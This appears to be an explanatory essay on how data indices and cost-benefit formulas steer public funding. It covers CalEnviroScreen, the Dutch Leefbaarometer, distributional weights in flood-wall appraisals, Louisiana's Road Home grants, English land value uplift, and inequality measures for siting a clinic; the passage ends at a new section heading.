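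This comparison produced the 104% rise in funding (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%) that Le and Espinoza cite. The total is $2.08 billion over four years (interval $1.56 billion to $2.41 billion), or about $1 million per tract. Some increase was to be expected because state law reserves a quarter of the proceeds from California's carbon market for designated communities.

Other versions of the calculation on the same data gave similar percentages, from 93% to 117%, and a separate method that matched similar tracts gave 83% to 93%. The dollar total is less certain. The researchers measured the effect close to the line, and extending it to all 2,007 tracts assumes that the most burdened places gain in about the same proportion. They also had to estimate where some of the money went, because the state recorded certain projects only by assembly district. The data left out private funding,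 so the researchers consider their estimate too low.

People in tracts that miss the cut-off lose funding. About 400 excluded tracts would have qualified under the model with all three changes, and the team estimates that they would have received another $632 million over the same period.

### Which groups gain and lose

The model with all three changes would shift designations towards tracts where more people of colour live in poverty, but would reduce designations among people of colour overall. Anyone choosing between the two models on grounds of racial equity would have to decide which of these effects matters more.

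The choice of health indicators poses a similar problem. CalEnviroScreen 4.0 had only three: low birth weight, emergency visits for asthma and emergency visits for heart attacks. Pollution plausibly contributes to kidney disease and cancer too, which is a reason to include them, but Huynh and colleagues found that tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation if such illnesses were added. Low birth weight is especially common among Black infants, and each new indicator reduces its share of the score. Cancer also affects Black residents disproportionately, but less so.

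Immigrants could gain from a different measure of breathing problems. Emergency visits are a poor measure of these problems among people who avoid emergency rooms or who come from countries where asthma is rarer. When the team used survey estimates of COPD instead, more tracts qualified where at least 30% of residents were born abroad. Below 30%, the two measures gave similar results.

Having so many defensible options also leaves room for abuse. Huynh and colleagues had a computer search for the combination of scale, formula, health indicators and weights that would most help or hurt one political party. They assigned each tract to the party of its state assembly member and kept every weight between 0.1 and 0.9. For the party with fewer designated tracts, the search could raise the number by 39% or cut it by 34%. A determined insider could do the same, but the researchers do not report that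 anyone has, and an insider would have to defend the odd weights in public.

The researchers' main remedy is to designate a tract if it qualifies under any of several models. CalEPA partly did this in 2022 by letting tracts keep their designation from version 3.0. The researchers calculate that this change reduced the model's sensitivity by about 41%, and that adding their own alternative as a third model would bring the reduction to 71%. The third model would also increase the number of designated tracts by 10%. Each tract would then get slightly less money if the budget stayed the same, but that seems reasonable if it keeps places from being excluded because of a technical choice in the model.

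They also suggest averaging several models, funding in tiers, or lotteries in which a tract's chances depend on its score and the score's uncertainty. With tiers, a tract that slipped one place below a cut-off would lose some money instead of all of it. They recommend an outside committee of experts and community leaders for the choices that no calculation can settle.

### California's reply

The state first responded in February 2024, just after a journal published the audit as *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024). A state spokesperson said officials were reviewing the recommendations, according to KALW's *Stanford study finds serious flaws in “CalEnviroScreen” system*.

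Version 5.0, the current version, came out on 1 July 2026. It uses the same formula with newer data and two more indicators, diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution. August and colleagues concede that the index is sensitive to the choice of indicators and to how the state combines them. They also mention the concerns about excluded communities and political manipulation. They respond that the methods are simple and reproducible, and that public involvement helps prevent misuse.

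When commenters asked for different weights, OEHHA replied that major changes to the model were "not feasible" for this version. In its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), the agency promises to revisit weighting when it considers climate indicators for version 6.0, work it plans to begin in 2027.

Public review did catch errors. Residents of Bayview-Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighbourhood beside a contaminated former naval shipyard, protested when a local tract's score fell sharply in the draft. OEHHA checked and found that it had left out some diesel emissions, and that a wrong address had removed a hazardous waste site from the tract. It corrected both. But public review works best where residents are organised enough to notice a mistake, and it does not fix flaws in the formula's design. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools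 for Environmental Justice* (2024) calls for both statistical tests of robustness and checks with communities. California relies heavily on community checks to defend its scores.

Population change also lowered the Hunters Point score, and no correction could fix that. The tract's population had doubled since version 4.0, and OEHHA thinks wealthier people moved into new homes there. Their incomes improved the tract's average without cleaning up anything for those who already lived nearby, so a place like this can lose help because richer people have arrived. The agency suspects a similar pattern in other formerly redlined parts of the Bay Area.

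Large changes are unusual. Between versions 4.0 and 5.0, 183 tracts moved by more than 30 percentile points, and only 38 of these had been above the cut-off. OEHHA attributes most of the falls among the 38 to new tract boundaries. It now marks tracts with sharp changes on its map and advises users to consult local data, but this does not restore eligibility to tracts that lost it.

CalEPA makes the decision about funding. It has published a preliminary list of disadvantaged communities based on version 5.0 and took comments until 14 August 2026, according to CSAC's *CalEPA Releases Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation for Public Comment* (2026).

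The new diabetes indicator should be tested separately. Adding it as a fourth health indicator cuts low birth weight's share of the population score from a sixth to an eighth, which is the dilution the audit warned about. Black neighbourhoods could lose out from this change, depending on how common diabetes is there compared with elsewhere.

### Weights from house prices and opinions

California's officials chose their weights, but the Dutch government's Leefbaarometer, or "livability meter", gets its weights from data. The interior ministry commissioned it in 2008. It is meant to estimate how pleasant residents find each place, and it now scores the whole country in squares of 100 by 100 metres.

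*Geluk in een klein hoekje*, a publication by the Dutch bank RegioBank, summarises the two models behind the Leefbaarometer. One relates a neighbourhood's features to what residents think of living there, using a national housing survey that had 67,000 respondents in 2018. The other relates those features to what people will pay to live there. The technical report on the current version, *Leefbaarometer 3.0 Instrumentontwikkeling* (Mandemakers, Leidelmeijer et al., 2021), calls them the judgement model and the behaviour model.

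Such a model fits an equation like y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where y is residents' satisfaction or the price of a home, and each x is a feature such as burglaries or the distance to a park. The fitted b's show how strongly each feature is associated with y, and researchers use them to help set the weights. House prices are used only to build the model, so a later housing boom does not raise a neighbourhood's score.

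Deriving weights from house prices and surveys spares officials from inventing them, but it turns the preferences of buyers and survey respondents into policy data. If people pay less for similar homes where more migrants live, the model will rate those places as less livable because of the migrants. The FHA's appraisers wrote that assumption into their manual, but a model fitted to prices can pick it up without anyone writing it down.

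Version 2.0 counted residents' origin. Its 100 indicators were grouped into five categories, including "Residents". *Leefbaarheid in Nederland 2018* (Leidelmeijer, Middeldorp and Marlet, 2019) names two main reasons, within the categories that mattered most, why scores in the south had lagged behind the rest of the country. These were more nuisance and a growing share of people from Central and Eastern Europe. A street's score could therefore fall because Polish workers moved in, even if its homes, shops and crime rate stayed the same.

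The researchers could defend this as description, since they set out to predict what residents think and included the features that predicted it. In version 2.0 they also reduced the influence of resident characteristics linked to income, because people with little money end up in less attractive places without necessarily having made them worse. The same reasoning applies to migrants who take the cheapest rooms they can find.

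Weights fitted to past data can also miss new harms. Version 2.0 included earthquake risk, which matters in the gas-producing province of Groningen. But its survey data were collected just before a large earthquake there in August 2012, after which residents became less satisfied. Leidelmeijer and colleagues thought the weight for earthquake risk was probably too low and the area's scores were possibly too favourable.

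Version 3.0 removed the characteristics of residents, along with other features that people might find stigmatising, and replaced the "Residents" category with "Social cohesion". It has 94 indicators, including new ones for air quality, traffic accidents, social cohesion and how unsafe people feel.

The scores still follow class closely. *Leefbaarometer 2020 Verdiepende analyses* (Leidelmeijer, Burema and Mandemakers, 2022) estimates how likely a neighbourhood is to score good or better, given its share of highly educated residents. The chance is 16% where one in five residents are highly educated, 67% where two in five are, and 95% where three in five are.

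This could mean that poorer people really do live in worse surroundings and the index measures that correctly, or that feelings of insecurity or weak cohesion partly reflect who the neighbours are. Both are probably true, but the analysis cannot separate them. One clear benefit of removing the resident data is that researchers can now compare livability with residents' income or education, because the score no longer includes those characteristics.

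### From a low score to housing policy

A low Dutch score does not automatically lead to a payment. In *Brief van de Minister voor Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), the interior minister described the index to parliament as a tool for monitoring and spotting problems. Still, it can influence where governments intervene. In their report on 2018, Leidelmeijer and colleagues used it to test a new way to identify priority areas, including "vulnerable districts" with long-standing problems. Some of the forty priority districts the government had named in 2007 no longer contained any area with a failing score.

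The same report looked for tipping points in housing. Areas often developed less well than average between 2012 and 2018 if housing associations owned more than 40% to 50% of homes, or if cheap private rentals made up more than 30% to 40%. Rotterdam had the lowest score of any Dutch municipality, apart from some small islands. Areas with mostly cheap rentals fell further behind in Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht, but in Amsterdam they did better than the rest of the city.

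A city could read those tipping points as a reason to have fewer cheap homes in one place. Under version 2.0, replacing old rentals with new, more expensive homes could have raised the score twice, once for the buildings and again for the change in residents. This could have happened even if the former tenants were no better off, because the index scores places and does not follow the people who leave them.

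Version 3.0 removed the second of those rewards, but an area's score can still rise because different people live there. Leidelmeijer and colleagues (2022) studied areas that rose from a failing score in 2014 to a passing one in 2020. In one group of areas that started with very low scores, better housing was a main reason for the rise. Most of the residents there were new, and residents were notably positive about the upkeep of the homes. Some may have moved into additional homes without displacing anyone. To find out whether the earlier residents benefited, a city would have to trace where they went and ask how they live now.

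## Whose gains count when benefits are measured in money?

California's officials had to decide how much weight to give asthma relative to ozone. Economists can avoid that kind of choice with a cost-benefit analysis, in which they value every effect of a project in money, using prices instead of weights. They then work out a benefit-cost ratio, like the one England uses to rank its flood schemes. But prices depend partly on how much money buyers have, and house prices also reflect how lenders and buyers treated a neighbourhood in the past.

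When a benefit has a market price, analysts start from that price. Otherwise they estimate willingness to pay, the most people would give up to get the benefit. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging public spending, suggests valuing green space by how much more people pay for homes near it. Benefits in later years count for less. At the current UK discount rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 of benefits five years from now counts as £842.

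None of this requires machine learning. But a planning agent told to maximise total monetary benefits would use the same prices, so it would tend to favour the same places.

### One flood wall, two streets

Suppose a state can build a flood wall in front of one of two streets, Orchard Quay or Tanner's Row. Each has 100 houses of the same size and construction, and either wall would cost $10 million. Without a wall, floods over the coming decades would cost owners 30% of the value of their homes, in today's money. Houses sell for $600,000 in Orchard Quay and $200,000 in Tanner's Row.

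The wall at Orchard Quay would prevent losses of 100 × $600,000 × 0.3 = $18 million, so its benefit-cost ratio is 1.8. The wall at Tanner's Row would prevent losses of $6 million, so its ratio is 0.6. Both walls would protect the same number of homes from the same amount of water, but an official who funds only projects with a ratio above 1 would build only the wall at Orchard Quay.

The larger figure reflects a real difference, since owners in Orchard Quay stand to lose more money. But the gap depends on measuring damage by market value. New plaster and wiring cost about the same on both streets, so an analyst who counted repair bills instead would find the two walls about equally valuable.

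Market values also carry past discrimination forward. At the borders between C and D areas on the 1930s mortgage-risk maps, Aaronson and colleagues found that house values in 1980 were about 27% lower on the D side. If a flood wall's benefits were 27% lower, its benefit-cost ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.88. This can happen even if the analyst knows nothing about race or the maps. If the street then floods because the wall wasn't built, house prices may fall further, which would reduce the wall's estimated benefits in the next appraisal.

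Governments already avoid this problem when they value lives. The UK uses an average value for a small reduction in the risk of death, so preventing a death counts for as much in Tanner's Row as in Orchard Quay. In the United States, *Circular A-94* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance on public investment, allowed agencies to value houses in a similar way, using a national average home value. If that average were $400,000, both walls would have a ratio of 1.2.

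### Making a poor household's dollar count for more

Another option is to keep the market prices and multiply each group's gains by a distributional weight. The usual formula is

w = (reference income ÷ recipient's income)^ε.

The reference is normally the national median income. The exponent ε describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ε is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. If ε is 1.4, the default that OMB chose in 2023, it is worth 2.6 times as much. The UK Treasury uses 1.3. An exponent of 0 gives everyone a weight of 1, as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

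Suppose the median income is $120,000 in Orchard Quay, $40,000 in Tanner's Row and $80,000 nationally. The table shows the benefit-cost ratio of each wall under four exponents. The $10 million cost is unweighted, as if taxpayers earning the national median income paid it.

| Street | ε = 0 (no weights) | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.3 (UK) | ε = 1.4 (US, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard Quay | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
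| Tanner's Row | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

The two walls score the same when ε is 1, because houses on both streets cost five times the residents' income, and a weight inversely proportional to income cancels the difference in prices. Wherever losses are proportional to income, an exponent of 1 counts each household equally, and only a higher exponent favours poorer households.

Combining weights with an average home value would correct for income twice. With every house valued at $400,000 and an exponent of 1.4, Tanner's Row would score 3.17 and Orchard Quay 0.68. OMB warned agencies to be careful about this.

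The argument for weights is that $1,000 makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argues that a weighted dollar stands for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. On this view, the unweighted analysis is the biased one, because it measures benefits by willingness to pay, which also depends on what people can afford. OMB gave another reason, that market-based methods tend to put low values on the things poorer people use.

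Income weights do not fully correct for discriminatory prices. If residents of a Black neighbourhood earned the national median income but their houses sold for 27% less than similar ones elsewhere, the neighbourhood's weight would be 1 under any exponent, and the whole price gap would remain. Using an average home value or repair costs instead of sale prices would remove it.

### Objections to the weights

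The choice of exponent is contested, and it can decide which wall gets built. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites one study that estimates it at 1.3 and another at 1.5, yet assumes 1.0 to calculate the discount rate. The Treasury therefore uses 1.0 to compare richer and poorer generations and 1.3 to compare richer and poorer households today. The two streets tie at 1.0, but Tanner's Row wins clearly at 1.3. Uncertainty between 1.0 and 1.5 is a poor reason to use 0, which is further from the evidence than any of these values.

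Viscusi's *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* (2024) makes a more political objection, that officials had replaced society's view of social welfare with their own. No legislature voted for either 1.4 or 0, but an agency has to use some number.

Weights can also lead a government to choose a project with smaller total gains. Building at Tanner's Row means giving up $18 million of protection to get $6 million. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of OMB's draft rules, wanted the main estimate to use conventional market values, with separate figures for the groups that gain and lose. Decision-makers could then see what they were giving up for a fairer distribution. This is a good reason to publish both figures, but it doesn't settle which one should determine the ranking.

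Many economists would rather leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. In the example, the state could build the wall at Orchard Quay, tax its residents and give $7 million to Tanner's Row, more than the $6 million a wall there would save. OMB estimated in 2023 that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy about 25 cents. Even if Orchard Quay also bore that cost, it would pay $8.75 million for $18 million of protection. Both streets would be better off than if the state had built at Tanner's Row.

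That argument works only if someone makes the payment. A flood agency usually cannot tax one street to compensate another, and if nobody else pays, Tanner's Row gets neither the wall nor the money. The $6 million figure comes from house prices. If the residents would face repair bills three times as high, $7 million is not enough to compensate them.

The hardest practical problem is finding out who ends up with the benefit. If the households in Tanner's Row are tenants, their landlords may raise the rent once the street is safe. Suppose the landlords earn $160,000 and capture the whole gain. With an exponent of 1.4, their weight is 0.38, and the ratio falls from 1.58 to 0.23. An analyst who looked only at the residents' incomes would count the landlords' gain as a gain to the poor.

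Batley and colleagues at the University of Leeds and the consultancy Systra examined this problem for roads and railways in *Distribution Incidence Research* (2026), a study for the UK's Department for Transport. They found the case for weights "persuasive", but could not produce usable estimates of how much of the benefit travellers keep once better transport changes rents, wages and prices. They also found only a handful of British transport models that separate travellers by income. They warn that weighted and unweighted ratios are on different scales. Weighted ratios can rank projects, but the 1.58 for Tanner's Row shouldn't be judged against a pass mark designed for unweighted ones.

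### Where the official rules stand

The United States adopted distributional weights in November 2023 and dropped them within 18 months. OMB revised Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers public investment and so matters more for flood walls. The new A-94 let agencies choose whether to use weights and whether to present the weighted figure as the main estimate or a supplement.

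President Trump ordered the withdrawal of the new A-4 in January 2025 (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB withdrew it in February and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). By then the weights had applied to proposed regulations for less than a year. On 8 April, OMB's director revoked the investment guidance and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

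Liscow and Sunstein point out in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the goal of the 1992 Circular A-94 is "to promote efficient resource allocation". Under the circular, agencies should discuss significant effects on different groups, but it has no formula for weighting them. This affects flood projects because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has long based its benefit-cost test for mitigation grants on the circular. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the largest flood defences, appraises them under separate rules for water projects.

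The UK has kept its weights. Analysts may use them but must then show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. They should estimate how much each group's welfare changes if redistribution is a goal of the project or if the project's effects on different groups are highly significant. But Batley and colleagues found that governments around the world rarely use weights in official work, and never in transport. The formula's inclusion in the Green Book is therefore a poor guide to how often it changes a decision.

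The Treasury has also tried to make the ratio less important. The 2026 edition tells officials not to reject a project just because its ratio is below some threshold, and says that even a ratio below 1 may be acceptable if there are large benefits that nobody can price. It also tells them to use ratios only to compare ways of meeting the same objective. Defra still ranks flood schemes across England by benefit-cost ratio, presumably because they all aim to reduce flooding and so meet this condition. The minimum shares for deprived areas then partly substitute for weights, without anyone having to choose an exponent.

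### How Louisiana paid for rebuilding

Louisiana's Road Home programme shows what can happen when a government uses house prices to decide how much help people get. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita destroyed or severely damaged about 123,000 owner-occupied homes in the state in 2005. Road Home paid their owners to rebuild, using federal money and a short formula:

grant = (pre-storm value or repair cost, whichever was lower) − insurance − FEMA aid.

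The most anyone could get was $150,000, and the state took off a further 30% for owners who had no insurance.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the programme with two Louisiana news organisations and compared homeowners in two New Orleans neighbourhoods. Lakeview was almost entirely white, and Gentilly Woods was more than two-thirds Black. Both lay below sea level and had similar post-war houses, and the water reached the eaves of many homes in each. Rita Legrand and the Heissers each had a small ranch house.

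| | Rita Legrand, Lakeview | Cynthia and Charles Heisser, Gentilly Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Repair cost | $188,000 | $190,000 |
| Pre-storm value | $320,000 | $83,000 |
| Insurance and FEMA aid | $53,000 | $50,500 |
| Grant | $135,000 | $32,000 |
| Share of repair cost covered | 100% | 43% |

If the state had looked only at repair costs, the Heissers would have received $139,500. They appealed, and a new appraisal of $135,000 raised their grant to about $83,500. Counting insurance and FEMA aid, this covered about 70% of their repair costs. But their lender had made them use $40,000 of the insurance money to pay off their mortgage, and the FEMA aid was for living expenses, so they had only the grant to put toward $190,000 of repairs. Legrand had rebuilt by April 2007, but the Heissers didn't move back until 2018, after a charity helped them finish.

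In the Lower Ninth Ward the gap could be wider. Shelterforce (2015), a housing magazine, describes a house that had stood in 12 feet of water for six weeks. The repairs would have cost $199,461, but the family was entitled to $62,000 because that was what the house had been worth.

#### Why the state used house values

ProPublica's *Why Louisiana Road Home Program Based Grants on Home Values* traces the limit to negotiations over the federal bill around January 2006, when Louisiana was asking for more money and leaders in Washington worried about cost and corruption. Don Powell, who coordinated the rebuilding for President George W. Bush, recalled that several people suggested using pre-storm value to limit the grants. He indicated that nobody discussed whether the limit would affect some groups more than others.

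Officials also thought it wrong to pay someone $120,000 to repair a house worth $100,000, since disaster aid is not supposed to leave people better off than before. That principle is reasonable for an owner who means to sell, but it makes less sense for a family that wants to go home, because plasterboard costs no less in a cheaper neighbourhood. The limited budget doesn't justify the formula either, because the state could have saved money by paying everyone the same share of their repair costs.

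Melanie Ehrlich, a genetics professor who founded a residents' group, explained the problem to the programme's leaders in October 2006. Walter Leger, who led the state's work on housing, says he raised it with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD let the state count the value of land but refused to remove the limit.

In 2007 the state added a second grant, of up to $50,000, for owners with incomes no higher than 80% of the local median. It removed the $50,000 limit in 2009, so these owners could get their full repair cost, up to the overall maximum of $150,000. Like a distributional weight, the extra grant corrected for income, but it didn't help people with moderate incomes and undervalued homes. Almarie Ford, a Black social worker in New Orleans East, had about $297,000 of damage to a house that the state valued at $150,000. The state subtracted her insurance and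 gave her $3,468.

#### The lawsuit and the settlement

Ford, four other Black homeowners and two fair housing groups sued the state and HUD. They argued that the formula had a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule disproportionately harmed a legally protected group. About 93% of Black-owned homes in New Orleans had been worth less than $150,000, compared with 55% of white-owned homes. The plaintiffs also relied on a 2008 study by the nonprofit PolicyLink, which found that Black recipients were on average $39,082 short of their rebuilding costs after grants, insurance and FEMA aid, while white recipients were $30,863 short.

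In 2010, a district judge thought the plaintiffs were likely to win and wrote that the defendants had "offered no legitimate reason" for using pre-storm values. He barred the state from using those values in future grants. By then, his order could affect at most 141 Black applicants in New Orleans, and he held that the state's legal immunity prevented him from preserving money for people the state had already paid.

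The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reversed him in *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (2011). It was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the homeowners were unlikely to win. The judges insisted on looking at the whole formula and the whole state, because almost any grant formula contains some element that hurts some group somewhere. They pointed out that Black recipients had received larger grants on average than white recipients, and that PolicyLink's figures predated the removal of the $50,000 limit. They also called the shortfall in rebuilding costs a "completely artificial metric", partly because it depends on the size of the house someone used to own.

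The judges had a point about the outdated figures, but their preferred measure, the size of the grant, is harder to defend. Black owners had less insurance on average, so they could receive larger grants and still be less able to make their homes habitable. Leger said the plan was to help people repair their homes and move back in. For that aim, the share of the repair bill left unpaid seems a better measure than the size of the grant.

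The parties settled three months after the ruling. The state set aside $62 million for people who earned too much for the additional grants. Fewer than 500 people received any of it, and Ford was not among them. The state's 2010 analysis had found that 25,000 New Orleans homeowners got $1.2 billion less because their grants depended on house values instead of damage. The settlement was about 5% of that amount.

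#### Who was left short

The investigation later obtained the state's records and analysed 91,771 rebuilding grants, including the additional ones. In the poorest parts of New Orleans, where the median income was $15,000 or less, owners had to cover 30% of their rebuilding costs themselves, compared with 20% where the median income was above $75,000. Relative to local pay, the gap was wider. Owners in the poorest areas would have needed more than 43 months of average local pay to cover their share, and owners in the richest areas less than eight.

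The additional grants raised the average share of damage covered in poor, mostly Black areas from about 51% to about 70%. Those areas were then roughly level with middle-income non-white areas, but still behind even the poorest white ones. The gap between rich and poor areas was similar across the state, which weakens the appeals court's complaint that the homeowners had picked a favourable place to measure.

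The records were anonymous, so the reporters had to use the income and race of each area instead of each household. The state disputed the analysis, but two officials who had run the recovery called the findings troubling. White owners also lost out where homes were cheap. ProPublica's *Why Half of St. Bernard Parish Left After Hurricane Katrina* reports that low property values left St. Bernard Parish, a mostly white working-class area next to New Orleans, with a shortfall. The formula penalised owners of cheap houses, who in New Orleans were disproportionately Black families.

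HUD no longer lets states use its disaster grants to compensate owners for lost value. States must instead reimburse approved expenses such as repairs, which takes the house price out of the calculation.

### Land values and English housing money

English housing appraisals can favour expensive places through a measure called land value uplift, which is a site's value once homes can be built on it minus its value in its existing use. Analysts calculate the new value by taking the price the finished homes would sell for and subtracting the cost of building them, including a normal profit for the developer.

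Subtracting building costs magnifies differences in price. Suppose a government can spend £5 million cleaning up one of two old factory sites, one in a southern town and the other in a northern town. Each site has room for 100 homes and is worth £1 million today. A home would cost £200,000 to build in either town, but would sell for £400,000 in the southern town and £220,000 in the northern one.

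| Site | Land value with homes | Land value uplift | Uplift per £1 of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern town | £20 million | £19 million | £3.80 |
| Northern town | £2 million | £1 million | £0.20 |

Southern homes cost less than twice as much as northern ones, but the uplift is 19 times as large. High prices are a reason to favour the southern site, since they are a sign that many more people want to live there than can find a home. But the uplift leaves out most of what a new estate might do for a declining town, such as replacing a derelict factory or improving the surrounding streets.

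A funding rule had a similar effect. From 2018 the government steered 80% of the money in several English housing funds to the areas with the worst affordability, measured by house prices relative to local earnings. The government reasoned that new homes would help most where people were least able to afford one, and expensive cities do have many poor tenants. But cheap areas with run-down housing look affordable by this measure, so much of the North and Midlands had to compete for the remaining 20%. In its levelling-up white paper of February 2022, the government said the "80/20 rule" had in practice favoured London and the South East. It promised to scrap the rule and put more money into reusing old industrial land in the North and Midlands.

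Dropping the rule did not change how analysts value a site. Regional leaders had complained for years that the Green Book held back investment outside the south-east, but the government's 2025 review found no conclusive evidence that the method itself was biased towards certain regions (HM Treasury, 2025). That finding is consistent with the example above, because a method can count every pound equally and still direct more money to places where land is expensive.

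The 2026 edition keeps land value uplift but tells analysts to add the extra benefit that social housing brings to people on low incomes. It also says that effects on the surrounding area may change the decision, particularly in places that need regeneration. The government is testing a broader approach in Liverpool, Birmingham, Plymouth and Port Talbot, where officials will appraise housing, transport and other projects as one package for each place. HM Treasury promised guidance on this for the autumn in *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). Webster's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), written for the Greater London Authority, notes that the 2026 edition makes no major changes to place-based analysis, so analysts have little new to work with until the guidance takes effect.

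## How is a fair distribution measured?

Distributional weights change how much a dollar counts, depending on who receives it. Planners can also measure how a plan distributes something physical, such as travel time or pollution, without converting it to money. Maguire and Sheriff (2011), in *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, prefer physical outcomes for judging environmental rules. One reason is that the usual money values describe small changes, so analysts cannot use them to compare whole distributions before and after a policy. But there are many ways to summarize a distribution of travel times as one number, and different methods can rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

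### Two sites for a clinic

Suppose a city with five neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each can afford one new clinic. The south plan would put it near Docks and Foundry, and the north plan would put it near Hillcrest. Lenders and landlords used to keep one minority out of Hillcrest and Parkside, and its 2,000 members, the excluded group in the table, still live mostly elsewhere. For simplicity, everyone in a given neighbourhood has the same income and the same journey to a clinic.

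| Neighbourhood | Income | Excluded group's share of residents | Minutes to clinic, south plan | Minutes to clinic, north plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillcrest | $120,000 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| Parkside | $80,000 | 10% | 15 | 15 |
| Quarry | $48,000 | 50% | 55 | 35 |
| Docks | $40,000 | 60% | 15 | 40 |
| Foundry | $30,000 | 70% | 15 | 40 |

Here is how the plans score on some common measures. Lower is better on all of them.

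| Measure | South plan | North plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 24 min | 28 min | South |
| Longest time | 55 min | 40 min | North |
| Range (longest minus shortest) | 40 min | 30 min | North |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28 | 0.24 | North |
| Kolm-Pollak time, low aversion to inequality | 28.3 min | 30.3 min | South |
| Kolm-Pollak time, high aversion to inequality | 33.5 min | 32.1 min | North |
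| Excluded group's mean time minus everyone else's | 2.1 min | 13.3 min | South |

The south plan has the better mean because most people would live close to the clinic, but the mean gives no special weight to Quarry's 55 minutes. The north plan does better on the longest time because it shortens Quarry's trip, but that measure leaves out the 25 minutes the plan adds to every trip from Docks and Foundry. The range can improve when the city makes Hillcrest's journey longer without shortening anyone else's.

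The Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes, takes in every neighbourhood. It compares each one with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here the x's are the travel times, n is the number of neighbourhoods and x̄ is the mean time. If all the travel times are the same, G is 0. Under either plan, the travel times for a pair of neighbourhoods differ by 17 minutes on average. The north plan has the lower Gini only because the formula divides by the mean, which is longer under that plan. Adding 10 minutes to every journey in the south plan would cut its Gini from 0.28 to 0.20, although everyone would be worse off.

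The ranking also depends on whether the analyst counts minutes spent on a journey or minutes saved out of an hour, where a 15-minute trip scores 45. With minutes saved, the Gini is 0.19 for the south plan and 0.21 for the north plan, so the south plan ranks first. Maguire and Sheriff warn of the same reversal when analysts switch between parts per billion of pollution and parts per billion of clean air.

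### Adjusting the average for inequality

A different family of measures starts from the mean and corrects it for inequality. The result is the equally distributed equivalent: the amount that, if everyone received it, would leave society as well off as the actual unequal distribution does. The best-known version, due to the economist Anthony Atkinson, is

E = [(1/N) Σ xᵢ^(1−a)]^(1/(1−a)).

N is the number of people, and a is the aversion to inequality, which must not equal 1 in this version. The parameter a works much like the exponent in a distributional weight. If a is 0, E is the mean, and as a grows, E moves towards the income of the poorest person. The mean income in the five neighbourhoods is $63,600, and with a = 2 the Atkinson equivalent is $50,000. By this standard, society could give up $13,600 per person for perfect equality.

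This makes sense for income, where a low number is bad. With travel time, the same formula gives the most weight to people who live closest to the clinic. For the south plan with a = 2, it lowers the mean of 24 minutes to 18.6, so inequality makes the journey appear shorter. If the city then took 10 minutes off Hillcrest's trip and added them to Quarry's, the figure would fall to 15.9, which would count as an improvement.

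Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, found that several pollution studies had made this kind of substitution. They showed that changing the sign of *a* repairs the Atkinson formula for burdens, but the repaired version can rank plans differently depending on whether it measures minutes spent or minutes saved.

The Kolm-Pollak form avoids both problems. For a burden, it is

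K = (1/k) ln[(1/N) Σ e^(kxᵢ)], with k = a × Σx/Σx².

(Published versions usually put minus signs in front of k and make k negative for burdens, which is equivalent.) The exponential makes each extra minute count for more on a long journey than on a short one. With a = 1, an extra minute counts 3.2 times as much for someone who travels 55 minutes as for someone who travels 15. With a = 2, it counts 10.5 times as much. The result is never below the mean, and it approaches the longest time as a grows.

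If every journey takes five minutes longer, K rises by exactly five minutes. An analyst who instead works with minutes saved, using the matching formula for benefits and the same k, always gets the same ranking. Sheriff and Maguire (2020) prove this in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* and call it the mirror property. The main drawback is that k depends on the unit of measurement, so an analyst who changes minutes to hours must rescale it. The analyst should also calculate k only once, from all the plans together, which gives k = 0.029a for the clinic.

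#### How much aversion is reasonable?

The low-aversion row in the table uses a = 1 and the high-aversion row uses a = 2. The two plans tie when a is about 1.6. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, give 0.5 to 2 as the typical range, so a planner could favour either clinic using a value within it. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024), a study of walking distances to food shops, uses 1. Sheriff and Maguire use 0.5 for their main results. They know of only one study that estimated this value for an environmental good, by asking people to judge a hypothetical clean-up programme. The mean was 0.72, which favours the south plan, and the median was 2.8, which favours the north plan.

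In other cases the choice makes no difference. Sheriff and Maguire tested the measure on a US proposal to limit formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, in the pressed wood used in homes and furniture. Adjusted for inequality, the risk of fatal cancer without the rule was 1.58 cases per million for Hispanic residents and 1.26 for white residents. It fell to 1.51 and 1.21 under the proposal, and to 1.32 and 1.08 under a stricter ban on resins with added formaldehyde. The stricter rule was better for both groups and narrowed the gap, and higher or lower values of *a* gave similar results. Choosing a site for the clinic is harder because every option leaves some people worse off.

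#### What software can optimise

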